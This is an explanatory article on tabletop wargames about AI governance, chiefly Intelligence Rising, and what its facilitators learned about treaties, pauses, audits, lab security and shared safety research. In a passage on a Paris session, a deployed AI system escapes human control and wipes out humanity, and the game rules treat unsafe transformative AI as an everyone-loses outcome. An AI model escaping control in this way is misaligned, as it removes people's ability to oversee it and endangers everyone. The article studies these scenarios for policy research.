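# Tabletop games and scenario exercises on AI governance: which policy goals held up

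## What policy games are and how they can test a goal

A policy game is an exercise in which people play ministers, company executives or other decision-makers and work through a crisis or a possible future. The method comes from the military. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, devised a *Kriegsspiel* (wargame) in the 1820s. Most armed forces copied it over the next two centuries, and businesses, emergency services and universities now use such games. Games about advanced AI are much newer. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) traces the game Intelligence Rising to a role-play on AI strategy that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge tried out in July 2017.

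Organisers hope a game will expose assumptions that look safe on paper but fail once people have to act on them, as a British game did in 1905. Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months playing out a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 transports were running by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and Germany won before Britain could help. The UK Ministry of Defence credits the game with prompting Britain to rewrite its mobilisation plans, but the ministry is promoting wargames, so its claim should be treated with some caution.

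Proposals for governing AI rest on untested assumptions of the same kind. Their advocates pursue nearer-term goals, such as a verified treaty or better protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system, which are all a thief needs to copy it). They hope these will make it safer when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions differ. There is no record of how such goals fared before. Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues, writing about national security in general, call this a "complexity-scarcity gap" because the situations are too complex to model from first principles and past cases are too few to generalise from. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) argues that role-play suits problems where the outcome depends on several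 actors reacting to one another, where nobody knows all the options, and where large changes and conflict are likely, and AI governance fits that description well.

### From discussion to wargame

An invented case helps to distinguish the types of exercise. An American company tells the White House that its next AI system will probably do most of its researchers' work. A Chinese company is six months behind. Officials in Washington are considering a verified pause, in which both countries would stop training larger systems and let each other's inspectors into their data centres.

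In a discussion exercise, a facilitator (the person who runs the session) briefs a group playing the US National Security Council and asks whether to offer the pause. The group argues for an hour and recommends the offer. The recommendation doesn't change what happens next, because the organisers wrote the rest of the scenario beforehand. *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes this as a simple form of tabletop exercise, in which the scenario stays constant while players discuss a list of problems. In FEMA's more advanced version, pre-scripted messages change the scenario during the session, and the facilitator works the players' decisions into it.

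A tabletop game with adjudicated outcomes adds a team playing China. That team accepts the pause in public but tells the facilitator in private that it will continue training at a hidden site. Someone must then decide whether the inspectors find the site. This decision is called adjudication, and the next turn starts from its result. Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* describes four methods. An expert, perhaps a former arms inspector, can judge. The players can discuss it until they agree on the most likely result. A computer model can estimate whether the site's electricity use would reveal it. Or a fixed rule can determine the result, for example that inspectors succeed on a die roll of five or six.

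A full wargame on the same pause would last several days and might add teams for chipmakers, intelligence agencies and allied governments. A separate group of adjudicators, known as a white cell, would decide outcomes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say such games take from months to a year or longer to plan. The "decision game", at the other end of their scale, is an hour or two of questions about a prompt, usually with no adjudication. The longer formats yield finer detail but take much more of experts' time.

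A scenario workshop may have no opposing team. Participants read several short descriptions of the future, such as one where China is level with the United States and another where it is two years behind, and discuss whether the pause would be worth having in each. FEMA stresses in its definition of a workshop that the group builds a product. A workshop on the pause might produce a list of preparations that make sense in every future discussed.

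Organisers use these names loosely. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that wargaming has no single commonly accepted definition. NATO Allied Command Transformation says a wargame needs players who make decisions, friction that makes those decisions hard, and consequences to which the players must respond. Intelligence Rising, which its designers class as a tabletop exercise, is also a wargame by that standard. People have also referred to the exercises in Day After AGI, a series run by the American policy research organisation RAND, as games, but their scenarios are written in advance, which makes them closer to discussion exercises. For testing whether a goal would survive, an exercise's label matters less than whether a player's decision changes what happens next.

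### What organisers want from a game

NATO Allied Command Transformation divides wargames into learning games, which give players experience of making decisions, and analytic games, which give the organisers information about decisions. Most games do some of both. But Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised in 1966 that designers do better to aim for one purpose, and the UK Ministry of Defence repeats his advice.

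In 2020, the game researcher E. M. Bartels distinguished four purposes for analytic games, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. System exploration games show how experts understand a problem and how they think it may develop. The pause scenario, for example, might reveal that most players expect the treaty's survival to depend on the supply of chips. Alternative conditions games compare the decisions people make in different settings, such as with and without inspectors. Innovation games are meant to produce options that break with the status quo. Players might propose a joint US–Chinese laboratory when the organisers had thought only of a pause. Evaluation games measure players' actions against a standard, such as whether anyone put an untested system into use.

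A game can test a goal when its purpose is alternative conditions or evaluation. Comparing conditions can show whether the inspectors changed what players did, and evaluation provides a standard for judging one ending better than another. A persuasive test of the pause would do both. It would use many runs (a run is one group playing the game once), some with the pause available and some without, and judge them all by a standard the organisers fixed before play. System exploration and innovation belong earlier in the work, when they produce candidate goals and suspicions about where a goal might fail. Those suspicions can be valuable, but they are evidence of what players believe about the pause, not of whether it would work.

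The best-documented AI exercises were mostly designed for purposes other than testing policy goals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching game that is also useful for exploring possible futures. The purpose of RAND's exercises is close to system exploration. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) set out to learn which issues players struggled with in an AI crisis, which capabilities they wished they had, and which response plans should be written. They say that judgements about the best policies will have to wait until each scenario has been run enough times. To learn how a treaty or an audit fared in these games, a reader therefore usually has to reconstruct the test from records that the organisers kept for another reason.

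### Covering more than one future

Whether a pause would work depends largely on three features of the future. The first is the speed of AI progress. If systems improve slowly, the two governments have years to set up inspections, but if they improve fast, they have perhaps only weeks. The second is how difficult it is to make AI safe. A pause may give researchers the time they need if safety is hard, but it sacrifices a great deal for little benefit if safety is easy. The third is who leads and by how much, since a state that is two years behind has different reasons to sign, and to cheat, than one that is level.

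Designers choose some of these features themselves. Avin and colleagues sped up the timeline of their role-play, partly so that players would recognise its political world. The designers of Intelligence Rising also chose a pace faster than their own median estimates, although they later found it closer to real events than they had expected. RAND's sessions are set 12 to 18 months in the future, with politics and technology otherwise much as they are today. Findings about treaties from these exercises therefore apply to treaties under time pressure.

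Organisers can vary the futures an exercise covers in three ways. The first is to start every run from much the same position and let play diverge, as Intelligence Rising does. Players' choices and the dice determine who leads and whether the most advanced AI turns out safe. Organisers don't have to design this variety, but they don't control it either. If the pause collapses in one run and survives in the next, the cause may be a shorter Chinese lead, a more trusting group of players or a lucky roll. Only patterns over many runs can separate these, which is why researchers at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, call for better analysis across games. RAND's repeated sessions are a more limited example. Four groups faced nearly the same scenario, so differences between them came mostly from the participants.

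The organisers can also change the starting conditions. In the invented case, they would move the Chinese company from six months behind to two years behind and change nothing else. The early free-form games that Avin and colleagues describe had varied starting conditions, with opening dates from 2020 to 2028 and casts drawn from governments, companies, campaign groups and international bodies, but too much changed at once. Avin and colleagues write that patterns were difficult to identify, and they moved to a more structured game with a fixed cast partly to have a better chance of finding some.

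The remaining way to test a goal is to take one group through several written scenarios. This method grew out of the scenario planning that Herman Kahn pioneered at RAND in the 1960s and the oil company Shell made famous during the 1973 oil crisis. The same people judge the same goal in each future, which removes the noise that comes from comparing different groups. But they face no opponent, so a workshop can show that officials would want the pause in every future without showing whether China would honour it in any of them.

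### Adopted, kept, helped

We can compare such different exercises by asking whether players chose the goal, whether it lasted, and, where it lasted, whether things ended better. Players can choose a goal that doesn't last, or one that lasts without improving the outcome. Intelligence Rising provides an example of failure on each of the three questions.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players rarely made independent audits of AI laboratories a priority, and the audits often weren't adopted. Companies in the game regularly promise one thing and do another, which the researchers consider a good reason for rigorous audits. The players' choices are limited evidence against audits, because the first structured version of the game allowed each team two policy actions a turn, so an audit had to compete with everything else a government wanted to do. Players may also have thought audits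 were worthwhile but not urgent.

In the few games where the parties agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, at least one party with large research resources usually broke the agreement, secretly or openly. Because such agreements were rare, the evidence on whether they last comes from a small part of the 43 games in the study. The evidence will be similarly limited for any goal that players seldom choose.

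Safety research is the most discouraging case, because players did adopt it and sometimes carried it through, yet the facilitators frequently saw very strong safety efforts end in failure. In those games, a state that had fallen behind started a conflict before the leader could use its system, fearing that the leader's dominance and values would become permanent. The games might have ended worse, or sooner, without the safety work, so these failures don't show that it is useless. Testing that would require comparing them with games in which the leader neglected safety and the runner-up behaved the same way.

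Not every exercise can answer all three questions. In a discussion exercise or workshop, players can recommend a pause, which is a mild form of adoption, but they have no chance to break it. Adjudicated games can address all three. Whether a goal is adopted depends largely on the players, while whether they keep it also depends on how easily the adjudicator lets them cheat. Whether it helped depends heavily on what the designers and the facilitator believe about the world, because they decide what a kept treaty leads to.

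Games are better at exposing a weakness than at measuring it. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, competitive play can reveal critical vulnerabilities in an idea, but a wargame is the wrong tool for producing a number. If four out of ten groups break the pause, that doesn't mean there is a 40% chance that China would. The groups' reasons for breaking it are more useful because a negotiator can try to address them.

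### The main exercises side by side

Exercises on advanced AI differ most in how far they play out the consequences of players' decisions. A RAND session lasts two hours and has no adjudication. A run of Intelligence Rising takes more than twice as long, and the facilitator has to judge most of the players' moves. *AI 2027*, a written scenario of very fast AI progress, has a tabletop exercise run by the same team. Governments and think tanks also hold workshops that compare several futures.

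| Exercise | Length of a run | Players | Adjudication | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early free-form AI role-play | 4–8 turns, covering 4–16 years of game time | 3–70 across all early events | Facilitator, sometimes with a random number generator | Avin and colleagues: topics and first patterns from over 30 events, including some semi-structured games |
| Intelligence Rising, September 2020 to July 2024 | About four and a half hours on average | Usually 8–12; 20–60 at conferences | Facilitator's judgement, with rules and dice | Gruetzemacher and colleagues: reflections of three facilitators on 43 games |
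| RAND's Day After AGI | Two hours, in two turns | 10–16 | None; RAND writes both turns in advance | Smith and colleagues: after-action report (the organisers' account of what participants said and did) on four runs of one scenario |

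## How Intelligence Rising is played

Intelligence Rising grew out of a 2017 role-play at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford. Shahar Avin, visiting from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), tried it out with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's undated project page, *Intelligence Rising*.

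Over the next two years, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran free-form versions in which players could attempt anything and the facilitator decided what happened as a result. Avin and colleagues told players to be realistic but not too cautious. They asked that about one action in ten be something the player thought the real person they were playing had only a 10% chance of doing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that in these early games, teams that neither did advanced AI research nor had direct power over those who did had few options and rarely changed the ending. This helps explain why the later game has so few teams.

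A five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019 produced the first structured version of the game. Eight players took part in pairs: a president and a defence chief for each of the United States and China, and a chief executive and a head of AI research for each of Alphabet and Tencent. A second workshop followed in February 2020. Because of the pandemic, the designers then built an online version, which they began testing that April using Google Slides and the chat service Discord. This version added formal conditions for winning and losing and simplified the choice of technologies. The simplification was probably an improvement, because the number of options had overwhelmed some earlier players, who picked at random.

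In-person games resumed in 2022, and players opened the same online materials on laptops and phones. The core rules, described below, changed little between September 2020 and July 2024. The main exception is the "policy tree", which the designers added in 2023 and based on recent research into policies for governing the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say little about how it works and left the games that used it out of their study, so we don't know whether players govern AI better when the game gives them more help with policy.

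### Teams, turns and scores

Players form four teams that represent the US government, the Chinese government, and one technology company from each country. The American company has usually been Alphabet or Microsoft, and the Chinese one Tencent or Baidu. By 2025 the choices included OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

Each turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. A game lasts four to six turns, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of introductory slides for players. The designers have also made a three-hour version, but Gruetzemacher told Axios that shortening the game "just doesn't work".

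Each turn, a team takes two policy actions, which can be anything the players can describe, from a treaty offer to a naval blockade. At least one must be public. The team also assigns all its AI "talent", a single score for researchers, data and computing power. Talent can go into basic research or into products and other applications, and a team may keep this work secret too. After negotiating, the teams commit to their choices without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator resolves them all together. The facilitator answers secret moves privately, so a company can sign a promise in public and secretly break it in the same turn.

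Four other scores describe what a team can do:

- **Soft power** is used to shape public opinion, attract researchers and pass laws.
- **Hard power** is military force.
- **Cyber power** is used to break into other teams' systems and to protect one's own.
- **Budget** pays for talent or for more of the other powers.

The facilitator settles uncertain results with six-sided dice, and a five or a six counts as a success. If one success is enough, the chance of getting at least one with *n* dice is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 33% for one die, 56% for two, 70% for three and 80% for four. In the 2019 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent it put into a project.

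### Technologies and the trouble they cause

The technology tree is a chart of possible inventions in which a team must complete earlier technologies before it can start on later ones. The online version has one lane for language and the ability to model the world, and another for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. The tree also includes safety technologies, which compete for the same talent as the other technologies.

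Completing a technology makes new cards available, each with a printed bonus. In the slides' example from the first level of the language lane, a general language model adds one point of talent, a product that continues a user's text adds one point of budget, and automated propaganda adds one point of soft power.

The tree has four levels, and the fourth leads to what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society as much as farming or industry did. A team can build it as AGI, which in this game means a single system that pursues goals, or as "comprehensive AI services", the researcher Eric Drexler's term for a large collection of specialised systems that together could do as much.

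New technologies also create "concerns", which are harmful side effects such as disinformation or unemployment. Players can use actions to reduce them. Unaddressed concerns tend to lower global stability, a shared score that starts at seven out of ten. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and create concerns unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight. A US election takes place every second turn. A die roll decides it, with the facilitator taking account of the economy, civil unrest and foreign interference.

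A team can win by safely developing either form of radically transformative AI. It can also win by keeping its soft power, hard power, cyber power or budget three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if a team develops radically transformative AI without sufficient safety measures. The slides list no victory that all four teams can share.

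### One turn, with invented numbers

All the scores, dice rolls and events in this example are invented. It is the fourth turn, covering 2030 and 2031, and global stability has fallen to four. Alphabet has five units of talent, Tencent has four, and the US and Chinese governments have two each. Both governments have five points of cyber power, and the companies have fewer. Each unit of talent gives a team one die, and one success is enough unless another team resists.

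During the negotiations, the US team asks Alphabet to accept outside safety tests before it releases new systems. Alphabet says it will not fight the law if the government lets in more foreign researchers. The teams then hand in their choices.

| Team | Choice | Dice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Public: require outside safety tests | 2, 5, 3 | The law passes |
| | Public: more visas for AI researchers | 1, 4 | Congress blocks the plan |
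| | Research: two talent on detecting propaganda | 2, 4 | No progress |
| China | Public: build chip factories | 5, 1 | +1 talent |
| | Secret: copy Alphabet's latest research | 6, 5, 2, 1 | Two successes |
| | Research: two talent on finding software flaws automatically | 6, 3 | +1 cyber power |
| Alphabet | Public: promote itself as a responsible company | 6, 2 | +1 soft power |
| | Secret: strengthen its network | 5, 3, 1 | One success |
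| | Research: three talent on a level-three language technology | 1, 5, 2 | Technology completed |
| | Research: two talent on an automated office assistant | 3, 6 | +1 budget and a new concern, unemployment |
| Tencent | Public: fund university scholarships | 2, 3 | No new talent |
| | Public: promise to publish its safety research | No roll | The promise stands |
| | Research: four talent on a safety technology | 5, 6, 1, 1 | Technology completed and published |

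Alphabet could have put all five dice into the language technology, for an 87% chance of completing it. It split them instead, which gave it a 70% chance of completing the technology and a 56% chance of getting the product. Both succeeded, though the chance of that was only 39%. Alphabet spent nothing on safety and will rely on what Tencent published.

The facilitator compares China's dice with Alphabet's to decide whether the theft succeeds. China has two successes to Alphabet's one, so the facilitator privately tells the Chinese players that they now have the new language technology. The facilitator must also decide whether Alphabet notices, and rules that it doesn't. Another facilitator might have let Alphabet find traces of the break-in, which could have started the next turn with a diplomatic crisis.

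The facilitator then updates the state of the world, and decides that the office assistant went on sale before the testing law took effect. Because of this, and because nobody has helped the clerks it replaced, global stability falls from four to three. The president's party would normally keep the White House on a roll of three or more, but the facilitator requires at least a four because of the job losses. The roll is a two, so from the next turn the US players must portray a president from the other party, who may not want to keep the testing law.

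China's cyber power is now six, one point higher than the US's. If China widens that lead to three points and holds it for a full turn, it wins the game without building AGI.

### What the facilitator decides

The rules set each team's number of actions and available technologies, the die rolls that counted as successes, the value of each card, the election date and the conditions for victory. Policy actions depend much more on the facilitator, who judges whether an action is possible, how hard it is, what success achieves and how the rest of the world reacts. In the example, the rules did not require three dice for the testing law or a loss of exactly one point of stability.

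Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention that facilitators judged some events differently, including what happens when a government tries to nationalise a company and how safe an advanced system turns out to be. An American attempt at nationalisation may need an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power to represent the company's challenge in court. Facilitators can also announce a discovery by an outside company or turn two teams into a joint organisation. They once added a separate rule for computing power because a participant asked for it.

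The game has an optional rule for international agreements, called the defection check. Once the parties have signed, the facilitator secretly asks each one whether it will comply. The more effort players put into verification (checking that the others comply), the harder it is to cheat. In another invented example, a company rolls three dice to hide a forbidden project. If inspections are weak, it needs only one success and escapes detection 70% of the time. If they are strong, it needs two, and the figure falls to 26%. A team that wants a treaty to last therefore has a reason to spend actions on inspections, even though it could use those actions for something else that turn.

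The last roll usually decides whether radically transformative AI is safe. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offers the team the option to delay deployment before this roll. Earlier safety research counts in the team's favour, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues say a roll is typically still needed even when everyone has honoured an agreement to wait for very strong evidence of safety. They want the roll to represent how hard it is to both govern such a system and make it safe.

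If several teams finish on the same turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the facilitator gives each system an 80% chance of being safe. The chance that every deployed system is safe is then 80% with one team, 64% with two, and 51% with three. A company can therefore do careful work and still lose because a rival's system is unsafe.

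### A game built to teach

CSER lists three purposes for the game: to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, to pass on lessons from research on AI governance, and to study how players think about these problems, which is the only research purpose of the three. The British charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has run the game since 2022. The Charity Commission's *Governing document Technology Strategy Roleplay* lists the charity's official purpose as public education, particularly of "current and future decision makers", and the promotion of research to inform that teaching.

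About 150 people played in the 18 months to April 2024, according to Technology Strategy Roleplay's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024). The charity's clients have included government policy teams, technology companies, think tanks and students. One game with an academic partner ran over three sessions and ended with a seminar. The charity also passed £150,000 to a film company for a documentary based on its approach.

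Each game ends with a discussion. In the early versions, the facilitator also used this time to reveal what had happened in secret. Avin and colleagues used it to ask players which results they disagreed with and to warn them about the sped-up timeline. Teaching is also one reason to prefer in-person games. Gruetzemacher told Axios that online players tend to lose interest or answer their emails.

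Less is known about what players learn. CSER describes an evaluation that combines surveys before and after play, observation during the game and the facilitator's assessment. In 2024, Technology Strategy Roleplay said it was preparing a paper on how the game affects players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. In 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues said a study using surveys and interviews was still under way. That study doesn't appear to have been published as of October 2026, so there are no figures for how many players changed their minds, by how much or for how long.

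For now, the evidence consists of the designers' impressions. Avin and colleagues found that most early players wanted to play again and many wanted to read more, which is encouraging but is weak evidence that they learned anything. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe they have seen large changes in players' beliefs. They think players come to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, learn how much cybersecurity and computing power matter, and become humbler about their own plans because other teams so often wreck them. But they caution that these impressions come from talking to people during the game and immediately afterwards, when enthusiasm is likely to be highest.

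Surveying players before and after the game would improve on this, but it would still have weaknesses. Most players came from social circles already interested in AI, so their reactions may not be typical of ministers or company directors. The designers also wanted players to leave thinking that AI might advance faster than they had expected. A survey could show whether the game changed players' expectations in this way, but not whether their new expectations were correct. To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers would need to question players again months later, ideally alongside similar people who hadn't played.

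## What facilitators reported from 43 games of Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues base their study on almost 200 hours of play. Shahar Avin helped run 20 of the 43 games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15; some games had more than one facilitator. The fourth researcher, Alexander Saeri, ran none of the games but led the sessions in which the other three compared their experiences.

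### How the researchers made the record

The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game. On it, they could describe the early, middle, late and final stages, and rank eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, by how much each had featured. Facilitators completed the form for 17 of the 43 games and wrote a report for the client after about a quarter of all the games. That leaves at least about a third of the games with neither, and for those the study probably relies on memory alone.

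Saeri used the forms to remind each facilitator of the games they had run. Each facilitator then worked alone, listing answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. Saeri put the answers on an online whiteboard, and the facilitators sorted them into groups and discussed them. Working alone at first made it harder for one person's opinion to dominate. But the three had been swapping lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

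The study gives frequencies in words, such as "most games", "quite a few games" and "a large minority", so "quite a few" could mean six games or sixteen. The researchers didn't publish the rankings from the forms or say how many games had a treaty, an attack or a safe ending.

Most players knew more about AI than the general public. In at least 10 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk or work on it. The other 38 were for existing groups:

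| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and non-governmental organisations | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

The list has no category for governments. Twenty-one games took place in the UK, seven in the United States and eight entirely online. None took place in China, although half the teams in a standard game represent Chinese actors. Claims about how states behaved therefore mostly reflect how Western AI specialists and students think states would behave.

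### Agreements to slow down or share development

In most games, the two states raced each other through their companies, by funding them, buying their services or forming public-private partnerships with them. In "a large minority" of games, the states competed directly. Some races involved only the companies, especially when governments had left AI to them. If both governments stayed out, American companies had a better chance of reaching radically transformative AI first, but they often neglected safety, and China sometimes reacted violently.

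When players portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically, the race often led to serious negotiations only near the end of the game. With little time left, the two states usually failed to agree on terms. When they did rush to sign an agreement, one side often broke it, and cyberattacks or fighting followed in the closing minutes.

Defection was "common" in the few games where players agreed to slow down or share development, though the researchers don't report how many agreements or defections there were. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI until the safety research is complete, then continues in secret. A large team that cheats can finish the banned technology, while a small one may gain little.

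The facilitators think the best chance of a good ending comes from recognising the problem early, building trust over several years and then signing a treaty with strict verification. They think this partly because the hurried agreements did badly. But they don't report how many agreements had strict verification or how often those lasted. The game's treaty rule also rewards inspections, so if inspections helped a treaty survive, that would partly reflect the designers' assumption that they work.

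American elections could also break an agreement. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the US team often abandoned its earlier strategy, and other states could no longer rely on its promises. The researchers say these changes "tend to end badly for the world". The damage depended on how the players portrayed the new president, and the facilitators found that even American players struggled to switch between presidents of different parties. The pattern may reflect the players' own views as much as it reflects American politics. Gruetzemacher nevertheless told Axios that races in the game are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States.

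### Delaying a finished system and stopping earlier

No team delayed the deployment of radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost all games. Many players knew the arguments about AI risk well, and some had made them earlier in the same game while playing company executives.

But Gruetzemacher and colleagues also write that pausing AI development frequently led to better outcomes and often prevented a catastrophe. These pauses came before anyone had built AGI or comprehensive AI services, and gave players time to check safety thoroughly. The teams that refused to wait were at a later stage, about to deploy a system, so the two findings are compatible.

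A team that is ready to deploy has strong reasons to go ahead. It may be one roll from victory, a rival might finish on the same turn, and another team might steal its work or attack. If it waits, it loses the most while everyone shares the benefit. Stopping earlier is easier because nobody has a finished system to give up and all the teams can stop together. The researchers don't explain the refusals in this much detail, but they say that racing led companies to cut corners near the end.

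The good results from early pauses support the case for a verified pause, but less strongly than they first appear to. The researchers don't say how many games included a pause, whether the teams agreed to it jointly, or whether the teams that paused had also done more safety research. They call such caution "perhaps less realistic". The rules also favour pausing to do safety research, because that research counts on the last roll.

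In a later game, outside the 43, a team also wouldn't wait. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) describes the session, held in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. When human-level AI came within reach, no team spent anything on safety research that turn. Gruetzemacher, who was running the game, warned the players that this path would eventually lead to catastrophe. One team later deployed a system without being sure it was safe, and the system escaped human control and wiped out humanity. The ending depended on the facilitator and the rules, so it isn't evidence of what a real system would do. But the players themselves chose to deploy, after a clear warning.

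### Early regulation and audits

In most games, companies advanced faster than governments could plan. Government teams usually responded to harms only after they appeared, as the designers had expected when they wrote the rules. Some players were still working on misinformation or data governance while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing radically transformative AI. Slow policymaking "nearly always" reduced global stability. In the researchers' example, the stability score falls from seven to two or three by the fourth turn.

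Players on government teams often struggled to come up with effective regulations, and the facilitators see this as a reason for governments to consult outside experts early. The US team was also preoccupied with elections, and before a presidential vote it sometimes used its actions only to help the president's party win. Voters put little pressure on it to do otherwise. AI became the deciding issue in a presidential election in only a few games, and only near the end.

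Governments sometimes took strong action on safety in the early turns. In some of those games, they then turned to other goals and did little more on safety. The facilitators worry that real governments could become complacent in the same way and return to the problem only after a "warning shot", such as a serious accident. A law passed early may therefore need its own budget and staff to keep up with the technology after ministers lose interest.

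Players rarely made audits a priority, so the games provide almost no evidence on how well audits work. In most games, teams publicly condemned other teams for underhanded tactics that they were secretly using themselves, and American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. Audits might have exposed some of this, but the researchers don't describe a game in which an audit caught or missed a company's cheating.

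### Securing laboratories against theft

Theft of AI secrets was one of the most common events in the games. Governments spied more than companies, but companies spied too. In the early turns, teams used cyber power to steal or sabotage research. They also used older methods, such as when the Chinese government bribed Chinese citizens at Western AI companies to reveal secret work.

Theft late in the game could erase a team's comfortable lead, even as the facilitator resolved the last turn. It was "surprisingly common" for one bloc to lead in AI research while the other led in cyber power, which allowed the second to steal what the first had built. The victims had often neglected security and didn't expect the theft. Sometimes the two blocs then negotiated, and sometimes they attacked each other. In other games neither reacted and both deployed their systems, so twice as many systems had to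 be safe.

Companies and governments occasionally pooled their cyber power to defend against an expected attack, but the attacker could still succeed with a good roll. The researchers don't say how often teams invested in defence, or whether those that invested early lost fewer secrets. Their account is therefore much better evidence that poor security does damage than that any particular measure would fix it.

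Improving security can also alarm a rival. In the game, a single cyber power score covers both attack and defence, so a team that strengthens its defences also becomes better at attacking. The facilitators found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up armed forces, perhaps because hackers can prepare less visibly than armies. Players also seemed to feel that a cyberattack broke fewer norms than a military attack. Real governments can fund locks and guards without training more hackers, so this problem may be smaller outside the game.

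Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider security failures among the most likely triggers of conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race. They make an exception for a world in which countries build the most advanced AI together, as they built the International Space Station. This is a strong claim to base on a game, but it gives governments a reason beyond commercial loss to protect model weights.

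### Nationalisation and partnerships

The Chinese government and company teams often spent most of the game at the same table and planned their actions jointly, although nobody had told them to. Nationalisation mostly formalised this cooperation, but it could still change the balance of power. In one example, China nationalises Baidu and gains a decisive advantage in cyber power.

The US government had to bargain with companies, for instance by offering favourable regulation. In "quite a few games", companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. Joint organisations tended to appear in the middle of the game. Towards the end, the US government often tried to take more control, but this usually led to a public-private partnership. It very rarely used the Defense Production Act, which the researchers say would in effect let federal agencies take over companies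 critical to national security. By then, the companies had apparently become too rich and influential to be taken over.

According to the facilitators, nationalisation combined with an international agreement gave players the best chance of winning safely. This makes sense because the combination leaves fewer parties that can race or break the agreement. But only a few games had this combination, and in some of them deception still destroyed the agreement and led to conflict.

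A particular weakness of American partnerships was that the companies often kept the final decision on deployment while the state provided military protection. The government took on much of the danger of defending the system without gaining the power to hold it back. Who makes that decision matters a great deal, because no team in the 43 games held back over imminent safety concerns. A real-world partnership could give the government a veto over deployment in its founding contract, before the company has a system to deploy.

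It is hard to say how common full state control was, because the researchers sometimes include partnerships in "nationalisation". Their "large minority" of games with direct competition between states is therefore not a count of takeovers. Takeovers were rarer in the United States than in China, partly because facilitators required extra rolls for an American one.

### Shared safety research

In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, though sometimes only from halfway through. Companies spent a lot of time persuading both governments that safety mattered, and some set up joint research bodies with governments or with each other. Near the end, however, many companies ignored safety until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it, then rushed to complete the safety technologies they had skipped.

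Sharing this work helps even a selfish leader, because several teams often reached radically transformative AI on the final turn, and a rival's unsafe system could lead to a bad outcome for everyone.

The facilitators found that teams often reached the final turns with very different levels of safety research, and they give several reasons why the same might happen in reality. A laboratory may keep its safety research secret because publishing it would also reveal how to build more capable systems. Rivals may ignore public research or lack the skill to apply it. They may also not have enough time to adapt a safety method to a system it wasn't designed for, which is a good reason to start sharing long before anyone is ready to deploy.

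Running the games persuaded the facilitators that some companies or states should pay for common safety research even if others contribute nothing. They list shared findings and joint safety work among forms of cooperation that often led to better endings. However, they don't separate the effect of sharing from the effect of the trust that made it possible, and the teams that published their safety research may already have been the least likely to start a war.

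### Guarantees of states' autonomy

In "quite a few games", the bloc in second place attacked to try to stop the leader from reaching radically transformative AI, and the attacks undid a lot of careful safety work.

The players who were behind expected the first state with such AI to gain a decisive advantage over all others. Then they learned, from published research or spying, that the leader was close to deploying it. No treaty limited what the leader could do to other countries afterwards, and by then it might be too late to resist. Waiting looked to these players like accepting the end of their state's independence, so even a very dangerous attack seemed justified.

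This reasoning holds even if the leader's system is safe. Suppose the United States proves to China that its new system will do exactly what its owners want. China would no longer have to fear that the system will escape control, but it would still have to fear the owners. The proof could even increase that fear, because an obedient system would be a more reliable tool of domination.

Some attacks did have more to do with safety. China sometimes used force when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting precautions. Careful safety work could remove that motive, which is a reason to think it reduced the number of wars, though it couldn't prevent them all.

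The facilitators say that military conflict never improved the end of a game and made a safe outcome less likely. It destroyed data centres, teams lost researchers and safety research, and the survivors had a strong reason to deploy in a hurry. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons.

The facilitators came to believe that before anyone deploys such a system, states need a guarantee that whoever finishes first will let them keep their independence and form of government, whether democratic or not. They call agreements of this kind "often a necessary condition" for the best outcomes. Although they describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, they have become more accepting of a Chinese victory in the race, especially if such an agreement protected Western states. They would much prefer a Chinese victory to a global catastrophe.

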